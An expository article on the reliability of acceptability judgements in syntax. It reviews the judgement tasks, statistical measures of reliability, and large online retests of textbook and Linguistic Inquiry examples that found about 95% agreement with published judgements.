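# How reliable are linguistic judgement tasks? Replication of textbook grammaticality results in online experiments

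## Acceptability judgements and the meanings of reliability

An acceptability judgement is a speaker's report of how good or bad a sentence sounds in their own language. Linguists who work on syntax, the part of grammar that governs how words combine into sentences, have relied on such reports as their main evidence since Noam Chomsky reshaped the field in the 1950s and 1960s. Most published judgements come from the linguist writing the article and a few colleagues. Critics soon asked whether other speakers would agree, and whether the same speaker would give the same answer twice, but for decades few linguists thought a large test worth the trouble. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do short tasks for pay, made such tests cheaper, and since about 2010 researchers have tested hundreds of published examples on hundreds of ordinary speakers. The results also matter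 for computing, because researchers now use human judgements to evaluate language models.

Linguists ask for judgements because records of real speech and writing cannot replace them. A sentence may be missing from a huge corpus because it is impossible in the language, or just because nobody has happened to use it. Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, a handbook chapter on the method, add that real speech contains slips of the tongue, most of which speakers would reject on reflection.

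### Contrasts and stars

The evidence usually comes in pairs:

(1) a. There are three green books on the table.
 b. \*There are green three books on the table.

(2) a. I wonder who saw what.
 b. \*I wonder what who saw.

(3) a. Who did you say kissed Harriet?
 b. \*Who did you say that kissed Harriet?

Each pair illustrates a contrast between two closely matched sentence types, one of which the linguist claims is more acceptable than the other. An asterisk marks the sentence that the linguist finds unacceptable. The claim is about the sentence types, not the particular words. For example, pair (1), which Gross uses to introduce the subject in *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, is about the order of numerals and adjectives, so a pair about two red cars would have worked as well. Each concrete sentence or pair is called an item. *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments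 using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) examined examples marked with an asterisk or question mark in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and found that 79% came with an explicit comparison sentence. For the rest, the surrounding text implied a comparison sentence that any syntactician could construct.

Linguists have never quite agreed on what the star means. Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics*, a reissue of his 1996 book, reports that Fred Householder took both the credit and the blame for introducing it around 1958. By 1973 Householder was complaining that colleagues used it for "I would never say this", for "I bet you cannot find an example of this" and for "other people say this, but in my dialect we put it differently". Question marks are used even less consistently. One well-known paper on French uses "?" for a sentence that sounds literary and,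 a page later, for a sentence of marginal acceptability. Unusually, Avery Andrews defined his marks when he surveyed speakers of Icelandic. He needed six grades, from a tick down to a double star for "Horrible". The speakers unanimously gave the tick to three of his 20 sentences and the single star to none.

Sentence (3b) shows that sentences marked with the same symbol can differ greatly in acceptability. Syntacticians had treated it as being as bad as "Who did you ask whether loves Mary?", since both broke the same proposed rule. Nicholas Sobin asked 42 non-linguists to judge sentences of both types. As Schütze recounts, they rejected the *whether* type 97.6% of the time but the *that* type, like (3b), only 17.5% of the time, and 45.2% of the time they said they might use the *that* type themselves.

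According to *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research* (Gibson and Fedorenko, 2010), an author usually decides whether to star a sentence as unacceptable through an informal judgement, by considering a single sentence or pair and perhaps polling some colleagues. Schütze and Sprouse list how this differs from ordinary practice in psychology: fewer than ten speakers, most of them linguists, choose between two or three possible answers about a small number of items, and nobody analyses the answers systematically. A formal experiment uses many speakers, several items for most contrasts, and statistical analysis.

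### What a speaker can and cannot report

The mental grammar is the unconscious system of rules that lets a speaker build and understand sentences, and a sentence is grammatical if that system generates it. Speakers have no conscious access to this system, so they can report only how acceptable a sentence seems. Schütze and Sprouse, following Chomsky's 1965 usage, compare acceptability to loudness or pain because it is a perception that an experimenter can learn about only from a person's report. The older phrase "grammaticality judgement" still appears in many titles, although speakers cannot judge grammaticality directly.

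Acceptability depends on grammar, but also on length, memory, plausibility and word choice, so speakers can reject grammatical sentences and accept ungrammatical ones. In "The man that the woman that the dog bit likes eats fish", the rule that attaches a relative clause to a noun has applied twice, once inside the other. Most linguists hold that the grammar permits this, but readers lose track of who likes whom and rate such centre-embedded sentences very low. Conversely, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what would make it true.

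The linguist James McCawley argued that once you know why a sentence is bad, you gain nothing by also classifying it as grammatical or ungrammatical. Schütze replies that knowing why already tells you which it is, because "ungrammatical" just means that the cause lies in the grammar and not in, say, the limits of memory. That seems right. A thousand speakers can establish that a sentence sounds bad, but concluding that it is ungrammatical requires an inference about the cause, and adding more speakers does not make that inference any safer.

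It is unclear whether people judge something different when asked to consider only the grammar of a sentence rather than how natural it sounds. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* (Langsford, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 189 English speakers rated some sentences for how natural they sounded and others for whether they followed the rules of English. When asked about the rules, they gave lower ratings to sentences with verb agreement errors and higher ratings to centre-embedded sentences. However, a state-trace analysis, which tests whether two sets of ratings are compatible with one common ordering of the sentence types, did not rule out a single factor behind both kinds of rating (p = 0.18).

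### The tasks

In a yes-no task, the speaker sees one sentence at a time and calls it acceptable or unacceptable. The share of yes answers roughly indicates how acceptable the sentence is. But speakers may draw the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable in different places, and no speaker's boundary is guaranteed to match the one between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

In a rating task, speakers score each sentence, typically from 1 to 7 on a Likert scale. The scores show which of two sentences is better, by how much, and where each falls between awful and perfect. The method assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which no one can check directly. Some speakers also use only the middle or the top of the scale.

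Psychologists devised magnitude estimation to measure sensations such as brightness. In the linguistic version, the experimenter gives a reference sentence a value, say 100, and speakers score other sentences in proportion, so one that sounds twice as good gets 200. This is meant to yield true ratios and let speakers use as many grades as they like. But Schütze and Sprouse report that people keep returning to a few round numbers, often multiples of five or ten, and an experiment by Sprouse found that they could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability at all, possibly because nobody knows what zero acceptability would be. A comparison on German sentences found that the method was no more sensitive than an ordinary scale and that the answers varied more. It seems best to regard it as a rating task with no upper limit.

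Forced choice is the task closest to the way linguists argue. The speaker sees both members of a pair and picks the more acceptable one. If there is no difference, the choices should split about evenly. This task tends to pick up small differences that ratings miss. But it gives only indirect evidence of their size, through the share of speakers who choose each member, and it doesn't show how acceptable either sentence is on its own. If nine speakers in ten prefer (2a) to (2b), then (2b) might be completely unacceptable or only slightly awkward.

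Ratings from different people need adjustment before anyone can pool them, and the common device is the z-score. For each speaker, take the mean and standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of all that speaker's ratings. Then subtract the mean from each rating and divide by the standard deviation:

z = (rating − speaker's mean) / speaker's standard deviation

Suppose two speakers rate the same four sentences on a 7-point scale, and speaker B avoids the bottom half.

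| Sentence | A's rating | A's z-score | B's rating | B's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | 4 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.45 | 5 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.34 | 7 | 1.34 |

A's ratings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so A's z-score for sentence 3 is (5 − 4) / 2.24 = 0.45. B's ratings have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so B's z-score is (6 − 5.5) / 1.12 = 0.45. Their z-scores match for all four sentences, although their raw scores differ for three of them. A raw score of 5 is above A's average but below B's.

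The conversion keeps the order and relative spacing of each speaker's ratings, but if B really does find all these sentences fairly good, and is not just using the scale differently, the z-scores hide that. A sentence's z-score also depends on what else is in the questionnaire, since a mediocre sentence scores well among bad ones. Experimenters therefore add unrelated sentences, called fillers, that cover the whole range of acceptability.

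### Four things called reliability

The reliability of acceptability judgements can refer to four kinds of agreement. The first is between a formal experiment and the author's informal judgement, usually summarised by the convergence rate, which is the share of published contrasts for which the experiment finds the published direction. The others are agreement between two separate samples of speakers, between one speaker's answers on two occasions, and between the conclusions of two tasks, such as rating and forced choice. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

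A Dutch experiment published by Catherine Snow and Guus Meijer in 1977, and described at length by Schütze, shows how much different measures of reliability can differ. In separate sessions a week apart, 25 students who had taken no course in syntactic theory marked 24 sentences as good, bad or in between, and ranked the same sentences in groups of six. Speakers gave the same verdict on two sentences with the same structure in 70.8% of cases. This measures consistency within one session, which is an easier test than a retest after a delay. Agreement between speakers on the rankings was moderate, from 0.47 to 0.67 on an index where 1 means identical rankings. Even with all 25 speakers pooled, each group of six had at least one sentence whose place in the ranking contradicted its marks. Yet group averages agreed rather well when Snow and Meijer repeated the procedure with eight linguists. The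 two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.89 and their average marks at 0.84.

Snow and Meijer themselves warned that the 70.8% should be interpreted with caution. A speaker who marks every sentence "good" is perfectly consistent, but the answers reveal nothing about which sentences the speaker finds acceptable, and several of their speakers heavily favoured one answer. The eight linguists reached 94.3%, but they also favoured one answer, "bad". Any raw percentage of agreement has this weakness, because some of the agreement would have occurred by chance or habit.

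Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, has a stricter definition. Treat each observed score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score here is the average that would emerge if one could repeat the measurement endlessly under the same conditions, and it need not be "correct" in any deeper sense. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores (their spread, in squared units) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true share:

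reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the scores for a set of sentences have a variance of 4, and error accounts for 1 of it, the reliability is 3/4, or 0.75.

True scores cannot be observed, so researchers estimate this share by measuring twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Errors on the two occasions are independent, so the two sets have only the true scores in common, and their covariance equals the true variance. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If both occasions are equally noisy, that product is the observed variance. The correlation therefore equals the true variance divided by the observed variance, which is the reliability. In the example, it should be about 0.75.

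Estimating reliability from the correlation between two tests assumes that their errors are independent. Speakers who remember their first answers and repeat them carry their errors over to the second test, and the correlation then overstates the measure's reliability. A correlation also does not detect a uniform shift, so it is still perfect if everybody rates every sentence one point higher the second time.

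By this definition, reliability also depends on which sentences are judged. If the error variance stays at 1 but subtle, middling sentences whose true scores have a variance of only 0.5 replace the mixed set, reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.33, although the speakers are exactly as careful as before. High reliability for a list that runs from perfect English to word salad is therefore little evidence that judgements of the subtle contrasts linguists dispute are reliable.

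A reliable measure can still be invalid, because it may not measure what it is meant to measure. Gross's example is the ordeal by water, where people sink or float quite reliably, though this was never a valid test for witches. In linguistics, speakers consistently rate centre-embedded sentences low, and anyone who took the ratings as a direct reading of the grammar would conclude each time that the grammar forbids them. Shared training could also make judgements reliable without making them valid, if linguists who learned the same theory agree with one another because of it. However, a measure that is mostly error cannot be valid, so validity still requires some reliability.

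### The dispute before the large retests

Researchers have questioned acceptability judgements for nearly as long as linguists have used them. In 1961 Archibald Hill tried some of Chomsky's examples on a handful of informants and got answers that did not match Chomsky's. Around 1970 Guy Carden interviewed speakers about sentences like "All the boys didn't leave" and sorted them into three groups: those who took it to mean that not all left, those who took it to mean that none did, and those who could get both readings. James Heringer, using a written questionnaire, then found many speakers who accepted neither reading, a pattern absent from Carden's data, and a third study found 17 different patterns of response among 48 people. The most cited criticism came from Nancy Spencer in 1973. She took 150 sentences from six linguistic articles, all marked there as clearly good or clearly bad, and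 showed them to 65 speakers with and without training in linguistics. For 73 of the 150, the speakers failed to confirm the published judgement. However, Schütze points out that Spencer counted a sentence as a failure whenever her speakers were split among themselves, and that she compared the pooled verdict of 65 people with the verdict of one. Any single speaker picked at random might have done as badly as the linguists. *Syntactic and semantic data* (1976), an article in *Language in Society*, reported further replication results and raised a different worry, that disagreements were, if anything, more common on the examples that mattered most to theory.

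The argument resumed in the 2000s. Wasow and Arnold (2005), in *Intuitions in linguistic argumentation*, objected to linguists' heavy reliance on one kind of data and to their unsystematic way of gathering it. Gibson and Fedorenko went further, saying that the judgements of researchers and their colleagues "cannot be trusted", since authors want their predictions to succeed and the colleagues they ask often know the hypothesis or wish to please. One of their examples was the accepted claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?", which experiments had not supported. Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff replied that the experiment lacked a control sentence, and supported this with their own judgements. Colin Phillips defended informal methods on other grounds. In Gross's summary of his case, a published judgement has already passed seminar audiences, conference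 audiences and referees, some of whom would be glad to see it fail, and readers can test it on themselves. Phillips argued that there is a crisis only if bad judgements have produced generalisations that are "widely accepted yet bogus". The critics' answer, given in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that if some published judgements are wrong, other researchers cannot know which ones. How much that matters depends on how many are wrong, which nobody knew in 2010. Gibson and Fedorenko had tested seven sentence types and did not claim to have picked them at random, so their results could not be used to calculate a failure rate. Sprouse and colleagues set out to find one by retesting first the examples of an entire textbook and then a random sample from a leading journal.

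## Retests of English examples from a textbook and a journal

### Every example in a textbook

The first large retest used *Core Syntax*, David Adger's popular 2003 textbook. Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 of its distinct US-English examples, so their result does not depend on which examples they picked. They recruited 440 ordinary speakers, used magnitude estimation and a yes-no task, and analysed the answers with three kinds of statistical test. The results differed from the book's judgements for at most 2% of the examples, or about nine.

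A mismatch can mean that the book is wrong, that the experiment missed a real difference, or that speakers misread the sentence. Sprouse and Almeida therefore call 98% a minimum. It is the replication rate if every mismatch was the book's fault, an assumption they thought was probably unfair to the book.

A high replication rate was unsurprising, because textbook authors want examples that students will find clear. Some of these examples are beyond dispute. A textbook might star "the bear snuffleds", an example from Linzen and Oseki (2018), to show that English past-tense verbs take no ending for person, and few participants in any experiment would accept it. The critics were more worried about newer and subtler contrasts in research articles, so testing those required a sample from a journal.

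### A random sample from a journal

*Linguistic Inquiry* is a leading journal of theoretical syntax, and its authors rely almost entirely on informal judgements. Of the 308 articles it published from 2001 to 2010, Sprouse and colleagues kept the 111 that dealt with syntax, drew mainly on US English and reported no formal experiment. Research assistants with little training in linguistics made the first count of the examples, so that the researchers' theoretical views could not affect which ones were included. The team's final estimate was that the articles contained about 3,635 distinct English examples of several types.

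| What the reader has to judge | Estimated number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable the sentence sounds | 1,743 | 48% |
| What the sentence can mean | 854 | 23% |
| Whether two noun phrases can refer to the same person or thing | 540 | 15% |
| How acceptable it sounds, where only a few words fit the pattern | 422 | 12% |
| How acceptable it sounds with a particular intonation | 76 | 2% |

The retest covered only the examples in the first row, because speakers can judge those without special instructions or equipment. Its result is therefore not direct evidence about the other half of the journal's English examples. Judgements of meaning might well replicate at a higher or lower rate.

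The researchers went through 308 randomly drawn examples to find 150 that were of the right type and carried an asterisk or a question mark. They wrote the missing comparison sentences for 31 of these. They later found that one contrast was in the sample twice, which left 149.

The researchers wrote new sentence pairs until every contrast had eight, because the result from a single pair might be due to an odd word. For example, the contrast between "I wonder who saw what" and "I wonder what who saw" might also be tested with "I forget who bought what" and "I forget what who bought". In all but six of the 1,200 pairs, both sentences used the same words, so that a rare or ugly word would lower both scores without changing the difference between them.

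The speakers were 936 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who were paid $2.50 each. A third of them did magnitude estimation, a third used a 7-point scale and a third made forced choices. To avoid tiring people, Sprouse and colleagues divided the contrasts into three groups of 50 and gave each speaker only one group. Each contrast had about 104 speakers in each task. In the two rating tasks, each speaker saw 100 sentences plus six warm-up sentences, with the two members of a contrast kept apart. In forced choice, each speaker saw 50 pairs, one sentence above the other, and half of the surveys reversed the order within each pair. The researchers excluded 21 people because of their answers about where they grew up and what language their parents spoke. They excluded nobody for strange judgements, so some careless answers presumably remain in the data.

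### How the task and the test change the rate

Whether a contrast replicates depends on what counts as a difference. Sprouse and colleagues applied five criteria to each of the three tasks and got 15 convergence rates, from 85% to 99%.

| Task | Direction only | One-tailed test | Two-tailed test | Mixed model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 99% | 93% | 92–93% | 85–87% | 89–90% |
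| 7-point scale | 97% | 93% | 93% | 87–89% | 89–90% |
| Forced choice | 97% | 94–95% | 94% | 95% | 94% |

Where the table gives two figures, the higher one also counts borderline results as successes.

The "direction only" criterion is met if the unstarred sentence has the higher average, by any amount. This is generous, because if two sentence types were equally acceptable, the one the linguist preferred would still get the higher average half the time by luck.

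A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result counts as significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. A one-tailed test checks only for a difference in the published direction. A two-tailed test can also detect a preference for the starred sentence, but it needs somewhat stronger evidence in each direction. In this study, the choice between them hardly mattered.

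The mixed model made more of a difference. An ordinary test allows for the possibility that another 104 speakers might have answered differently, and a mixed model also allows for the possibility that another eight pairs of sentences might have given a different result. A contrast that is strong in three pairs and absent in the other five can therefore be significant in an ordinary test but not in a mixed model. Some statisticians consider mixed models essential in language experiments. Others object that experimenters don't draw their sentences at random from a larger pool, and that treating them as a random sample makes real effects harder to detect. Sprouse and colleagues take the second view of their own materials, which they wrote to be representative and matched word for word, but they ran the mixed models anyway.

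If a difference and no difference are equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor gives the odds in favor of a difference after seeing the results. The researchers counted a contrast as confirmed if those odds were better than three to one. Like the mixed model, this criterion is stricter than an ordinary significance test, and it lowered the rates for both rating tasks.

Neither of the stricter criteria changed the forced-choice results much. In a rating task, the difference between two sentences is calculated from separate scores, each with its own error. In a forced-choice task, speakers compare the sentences directly, which gives the experiment more power to detect a real difference. With 104 speakers making one choice each, a split of 63 to 41 is already significant on a two-tailed test. The pairs in the forced-choice surveys also matched in wording, so speakers compared two versions of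 the same sentence. This probably explains why allowing for variation between sentences had so little effect.

Of the 15 rates, Sprouse and colleagues chose the one from forced choice with a mixed model, which is 141 of 149, or 95%. They argued that forced choice is the task closest to what linguists do when they compare two sentences, and the least likely to miss a real difference. The mixed model helps avoid mistaking a quirk of particular sentences for a general contrast, and it seemed to do so without losing power, since it confirmed as many contrasts as the simpler tests did. These are sensible reasons, although their choice also gives the highest rate apart from the direction-only criterion.

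The same team also found a rate of 95% in an earlier pair of experiments. In the first, 168 speakers judged 146 of the contrasts by magnitude estimation. In the second, another 96 speakers judged the contrasts that had failed, using forced choice. The agreement is reassuring, but the second experiment could only raise the rate, because it did not retest the contrasts that had passed.

Sprouse and colleagues tested a sample and not the whole journal, so they give the 95% a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.6 percentage points, based on the number of sentences in the sample and the estimated number in the journal. The margin can't be quite right at the upper end, where it goes past 100%. If each of the 149 contrasts is instead counted as a success or a failure, a standard calculation (the Wilson interval) gives a range of about 90% to 97% for the 141 successes. Both ranges are compatible with a true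 rate of 90% but not 75%, at least for forced choice and this type of example.

### Null results and reversals

A contrast fails to replicate if speakers show no reliable preference (a null result) or reliably prefer the starred sentence (a reversal). A null result may mean that the two sentence types are equally acceptable, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect a real difference. Testing more speakers or more sentences could still replicate the contrast. A reversal is positive evidence against the published claim and is hard to explain by a shortage of data.

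Counting the two separately shows where the lower convergence rates come from.

| Task | Test | As published | Null result | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | Two-tailed | 137 | 10 | 2 |
| Magnitude estimation | Mixed model | 127 | 20 | 2 |
| 7-point scale | Two-tailed | 138 | 9 | 2 |
| 7-point scale | Mixed model | 129 | 18 | 2 |
| Forced choice | Two-tailed | 140 | 6 | 3 |
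| Forced choice | Mixed model | 141 | 4 | 4 |

In the rating tasks, nine or ten confirmed contrasts became null results under the mixed model, while the number of reversals stayed at two. Speakers contradicted linguists on between 1% and 3% of the contrasts, depending on the task. For the other unconfirmed contrasts, which bring the confirmed share down to 85% at the bottom of the range, the evidence was too weak to satisfy the stricter test.

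The forced-choice task produced the fewest null results and the most reversals, as one would expect of a more powerful task, since power helps to detect differences in either direction. Eight contrasts failed in this task under the mixed model.

| Better, according to the article | Worse, according to the article | Forced choice | Rating tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is likely to appear a man. | There is likely a man to appear. | Reversal | Reversal in both |
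| Wallace stood more buckets than Gromit did in the garage. | Wallace stood more buckets in the garage than Gromit did in the basement. | Reversal | Reversal in both |
| We proclaimed John to the public to be a hero. | We proclaimed to the public John to be a hero. | Reversal | Null in both |
| I expect that everyone will visit Mary that you do. | I expect that everyone you do will visit Mary. | Reversal | Mostly null; as published on one test |
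| John wants for everyone to have fun that you do. | John wants for everyone you do to have fun. | Null | Null in both |
| What did you give to whom? | To whom did you give what? | Null | Null in both |
| Bill knows that such books John only reads at home. | The same sentence with "asked if" in place of "knows that" | Null | As published on the 7-point scale only |
| That John likes Mary Jane didn't believe. | John likes Mary Jane didn't believe. | Null, but close to significant as published | Null in both |

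Most of these sentences are hard to read, whichever column they are in. Few people would say "I expect that everyone will visit Mary that you do", and a speaker who finds both members of a pair bad has little to base a preference on. Several also depend on intonation. "That John likes Mary Jane didn't believe" makes sense with a pause after "Mary", but on the page a reader may take "Mary Jane" to be one person. Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge that non-linguists who don't know the intended intonation may misread a sentence or fail to make sense of it. Four of the eight contrasts gave the same result in all three tasks, two as reversals and two as null results, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those four. This consistency doesn't show whether the linguists or the speakers were wrong, because a sentence that is misread in one task will probably be misread in the others.

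The sentences about Wallace's buckets come from an article by Colin Phillips, who defends informal methods. His published judgement was a problem for his own theory, and part of the article argues that the problem is only apparent. He told Sprouse and colleagues that the reversal, if genuine, could strengthen his central analysis. In this case at least, if the judgement was mistaken, the mistake did not come from a bias toward his own theory.

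### A second sample from the same journal

A different group, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), which included the critic Edward Gibson, then repeated the exercise with new examples in *SNAP judgments*. They went back to the articles that Sprouse and colleagues had sampled and listed 814 contrasts in which the author directly compared a better and a worse English sentence. They removed 41 that the earlier study had tested and drew 101 of the remaining 773 at random. They dropped one that proved to be badly constructed, which left 100.

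The new study had more sentences for each contrast and many more judgements of each sentence type. Every contrast had 12 pairs of sentences: the published one, one by a member of the team and, in most cases, ten by undergraduates in a psycholinguistics class at MIT, which the researchers checked and corrected. In the rating experiment, each speaker read 606 sentences aloud to themselves and scored them from 1 to 7, in a survey about six times as long as those in the earlier study. The analysis included 224 speakers, and every survey had three pairs from each contrast, so each sentence type received roughly 670 ratings, compared with about 104 before. A forced-choice experiment used the same pairs with 201 speakers. In both experiments, the researchers excluded people whose answers mostly went against the published judgements or agreed with them too rarely, reasoning that these people were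 probably not doing the task. This reasoning is plausible, but the exclusions may have slightly raised the replication rates.

In the ratings, all 100 contrasts went in the published direction, and 92 of the differences were significant in a mixed model. Mahowald and colleagues also found 92 significant in forced choice, where six of the others were null and two were reversals. Altogether, 89 contrasts were significant in the published direction in both experiments, and five were in neither.

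The rating result is higher than the 85% to 87% that the earlier study got from ratings with a mixed model, most likely because it is based on more data. This suggests that many of the null results in the earlier ratings were real differences that the experiment had missed, as Sprouse and colleagues had suspected. The forced-choice result, 92 of 100, is slightly lower than their 141 of 149, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Together, the two samples give 233 of 249 contrasts, or 94%, with six reversals.

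### From tiny differences to unanimous ones

A barely detectable preference and a unanimous one count equally towards a convergence rate, so Mahowald and colleagues also measured the size of each difference using Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, a *d* above 0.8 is large, one between 0.5 and 0.8 is medium, and one below 0.5 is small. They found 66 large effects, 15 medium ones and 19 small ones. Seven of the small effects were below 0.2, the conventional minimum for an effect.

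The forced-choice results were similar. In 81 of the contrasts, participants chose the unstarred sentence more than three quarters of the time, and in 52 they chose it more than nine tenths of the time. Among the contrasts that passed, the unstarred sentence's share of the choices ranged from 58% to 99%. An article would mark the weakest and strongest of these the same way, with an asterisk on one sentence and nothing on the other.

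Mahowald and colleagues found that the contrasts ranged continuously in size from zero to very large. The sizes did not cluster, although linguists often talk as if sentences fell into a few groups, such as grammatical, marginal and ungrammatical. The mental grammar itself could still have sharp categories, since other influences on acceptability could blur them. But with a continuous range, the line between contrasts that replicate and contrasts that do not depends partly on the amount of data. In the rating experiment, a difference of 0.4 in z-scores had a 96% chance of reaching significance, and a difference of 0.2 had a 63% chance. With more data, the experiment would have detected more of the small contrasts.

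Four of the eight contrasts that failed in the ratings had differences of 0.11 to 0.25 in the published direction and might well pass with more data. The other four had differences of 0.03 or less. Linguists could hardly build on those four without first explaining why several hundred ratings of each sentence type did not show the published difference.

Both reversals were among those four. One was the claim that "There seem to have appeared some new candidates" is better than the same sentence with "seems". Only 39% of choices went to "seem". Mahowald and colleagues attribute this to colloquial English, in which many people now say "there seems" before a plural. The linguist may have correctly reported his own speech, or the rule he was taught, but differed from the participants. The other reversal was the claim that "asserted two students to have been at the demonstration" is better than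 "asserted that two students were at the demonstration" when the sentence continues with "during each other's hearings". Only 35% of choices went to the first version. The starred version, with "that", is supposed to be bad only if the detective made the assertion during the hearings. The researchers wrote their sentences to force that reading, but it demands close attention from someone halfway through 303 pairs.

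One construction caused problems in both samples. The linguist Luis López had judged "We proclaimed John to the public to be a hero" better than the version with "to the public" before "John", but speakers in the earlier study's forced-choice task preferred the second version. The later study happened to draw a closely related pair from the same article, with "We proved Smith to the authorities to be the thief" as the better sentence. Speakers' ratings agreed with López by a small but significant margin, but only 46% agreed with him in forced choice. Jeremy Hartman, who co-wrote the later study, had argued in 2011 that sentences like the one López preferred are bad for separate reasons. If he is right, López correctly starred the other sentence, and the problem is that it was compared with a sentence that is also bad.

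The case also shows that forced choice differs from a rating task in more than sensitivity. Speakers confirmed three contrasts significantly in the ratings but leaned against them, though not significantly, in forced choice. Another of these compared "Bill devoured a ham, and Mary did a similar thing with a chicken" with a version ending in "did so with a chicken". The "did so" sentence got clearly lower ratings on its own, but speakers chose it slightly more than half the time when they saw the two together. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that "did so" is unclear out of context, and that the other sentence provides the context by spelling out what it means. Seeing both sentences at once can therefore change how a speaker understands one of them, which is a reason not to rely on forced choice alone.

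### Later retests

Some recent work retests the results of earlier formal experiments instead of linguists' informal judgements. Poliak and colleagues (2025) reran an experiment by Liu and colleagues on English questions about part of a clause embedded under another verb, and obtained the same results. Both these questions and similar ones with adjectives, such as "What was Mary glad that John bought?", were more acceptable when they were made of more probable words and constructions. The replication supports the reliability of formal experiments, but it covers one family of sentences and does not add to the convergence rate.

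Juzek and Häussler (2020), in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*, argued that checking only the direction of a contrast is a weak test, because a starred sentence passes if speakers judge it worse than its partner. They added that linguists also compare sentences across pairs and across articles. In their collection of 2,619 acceptability judgements from the same ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, 57% were of unmarked sentences, and many of these had no starred partner.

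They drew 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences at random, whether or not they belonged together. All came from articles whose authors also used intermediate marks such as "?", so a star alone should have meant a clearly bad sentence. After exclusions, 111 speakers of American English rated all 100 sentences on a 7-point scale. If authors and speakers had agreed perfectly, the starred sentences would have averaged below the midpoint of 4 and the unmarked ones above it. Twenty sentences averaged on the wrong side. Converting the ratings to z-scores reduced this to 15. The averages rose almost in a straight line from the worst sentence to the best, with starred and unmarked sentences mixed in the middle.

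Juzek and Häussler summarised the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.457, which is usually called moderate agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They calculated it from individual ratings, excluding the 4s. About 73% of those ratings fell on the author's side of the scale, where chance would give about half. Agreement is higher for the average ratings, which fell on the expected side for 80 of 100 sentences. With a chance rate of one half, that would give a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Neither figure is comparable with the 95% from forced choice, which is based on the pooled preference of about 104 people between two matched sentences.

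Sprouse and colleagues had also looked for the cut-off in their own ratings that best separated 285 starred and unmarked sentence types. The best cut-off still misclassified 27 or 28 of them, or just under 10%. This test is more lenient than one with a fixed midpoint, since they chose the cut-off to fit the data. Each type also had eight versions, while Juzek and Häussler used only the published sentence, whose score could reflect an unlucky choice of words.

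The results for single sentences and for pairs can both be right, as two contrasts from the study by Mahowald and colleagues show. In a contrast from an article by Richard Larson and Franc Marušič, the starred sentences had an average z-score of 0.54 and the unstarred ones 0.80. In a contrast from an article by Danny Fox and Howard Lasnik, the starred sentences averaged −1.01 and the unstarred ones −0.09. Speakers confirmed both contrasts, in ratings and in forced choice. But they rated the starred sentences in the first contrast considerably higher than the unstarred sentences in the second, so no single cut-off could separate starred from unstarred sentences in both contrasts.

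## What a 95 per cent agreement rate does and does not show

When ordinary speakers choose between the two sentences of an English contrast from *Linguistic Inquiry*, they share the author's preference about 95% of the time. Critics and defenders of informal judgements mostly accept this figure but disagree about what it shows.

### Is 5% too much?

Nobody had defined a high agreement rate in advance, so Sprouse and colleagues borrowed a standard from experimental psychology. Psychologists who use a 5% significance level accept that their tests will wrongly report a difference in up to 5% of cases where none exists. Sprouse and colleagues inferred that researchers consider a 5% mismatch between a method's results and the truth small, or at least tolerable.

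Mahowald and colleagues reply that the two figures measure different things, following a 2013 argument by Edward Gibson, Steven Piantadosi and Evelina Fedorenko. In psychology, 5% is a limit each result has to meet. Many results are far below it, and the reader can see which ones. In linguistics, 5% is the share of all published judgements that speakers did not confirm, and a reader who sees only a star cannot tell which ones these are.

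A 5% significance level doesn't determine how many published findings are wrong. Suppose psychologists use that level to test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, with experiments that detect 80% of the true ones. They get 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so about 6% of their positive results are false. If only 100 of the hypotheses are true, they get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% are false. The significance level is therefore a poor standard for judging a whole field, and a 5% failure rate in linguistics could be better or worse than psychology's.

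Mahowald and colleagues also apply the rate to a single article. The articles behind the first journal sample have an average of 33 English examples, and 5% of that is about 1.6 doubtful judgements per article. This estimate is probably too high, because only about 16 of the 33 are standard acceptability judgements, the type that the 95% describes. Counting only those lowers the figure to 0.8. A contrast also normally takes two examples, so the number of doubtful contrasts is lower still. But even if an article has only eight contrasts, each with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and anyone building on the article would want to know which.

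Sprouse and colleagues mainly concluded that a complete switch to formal experiments would change only a small part of the published evidence. They did not say that linguists should be satisfied with 5% disagreement, but they pointed out that stricter standards have a drawback. A psychologist who lowers the significance level to 1%, for example, reports fewer false differences but misses more real ones. Mahowald and colleagues still want formal experiments. They argue that even with perfect agreement, published numbers would help readers who work in other fields or do not speak the language, since these readers cannot check a contrast against their own intuitions.

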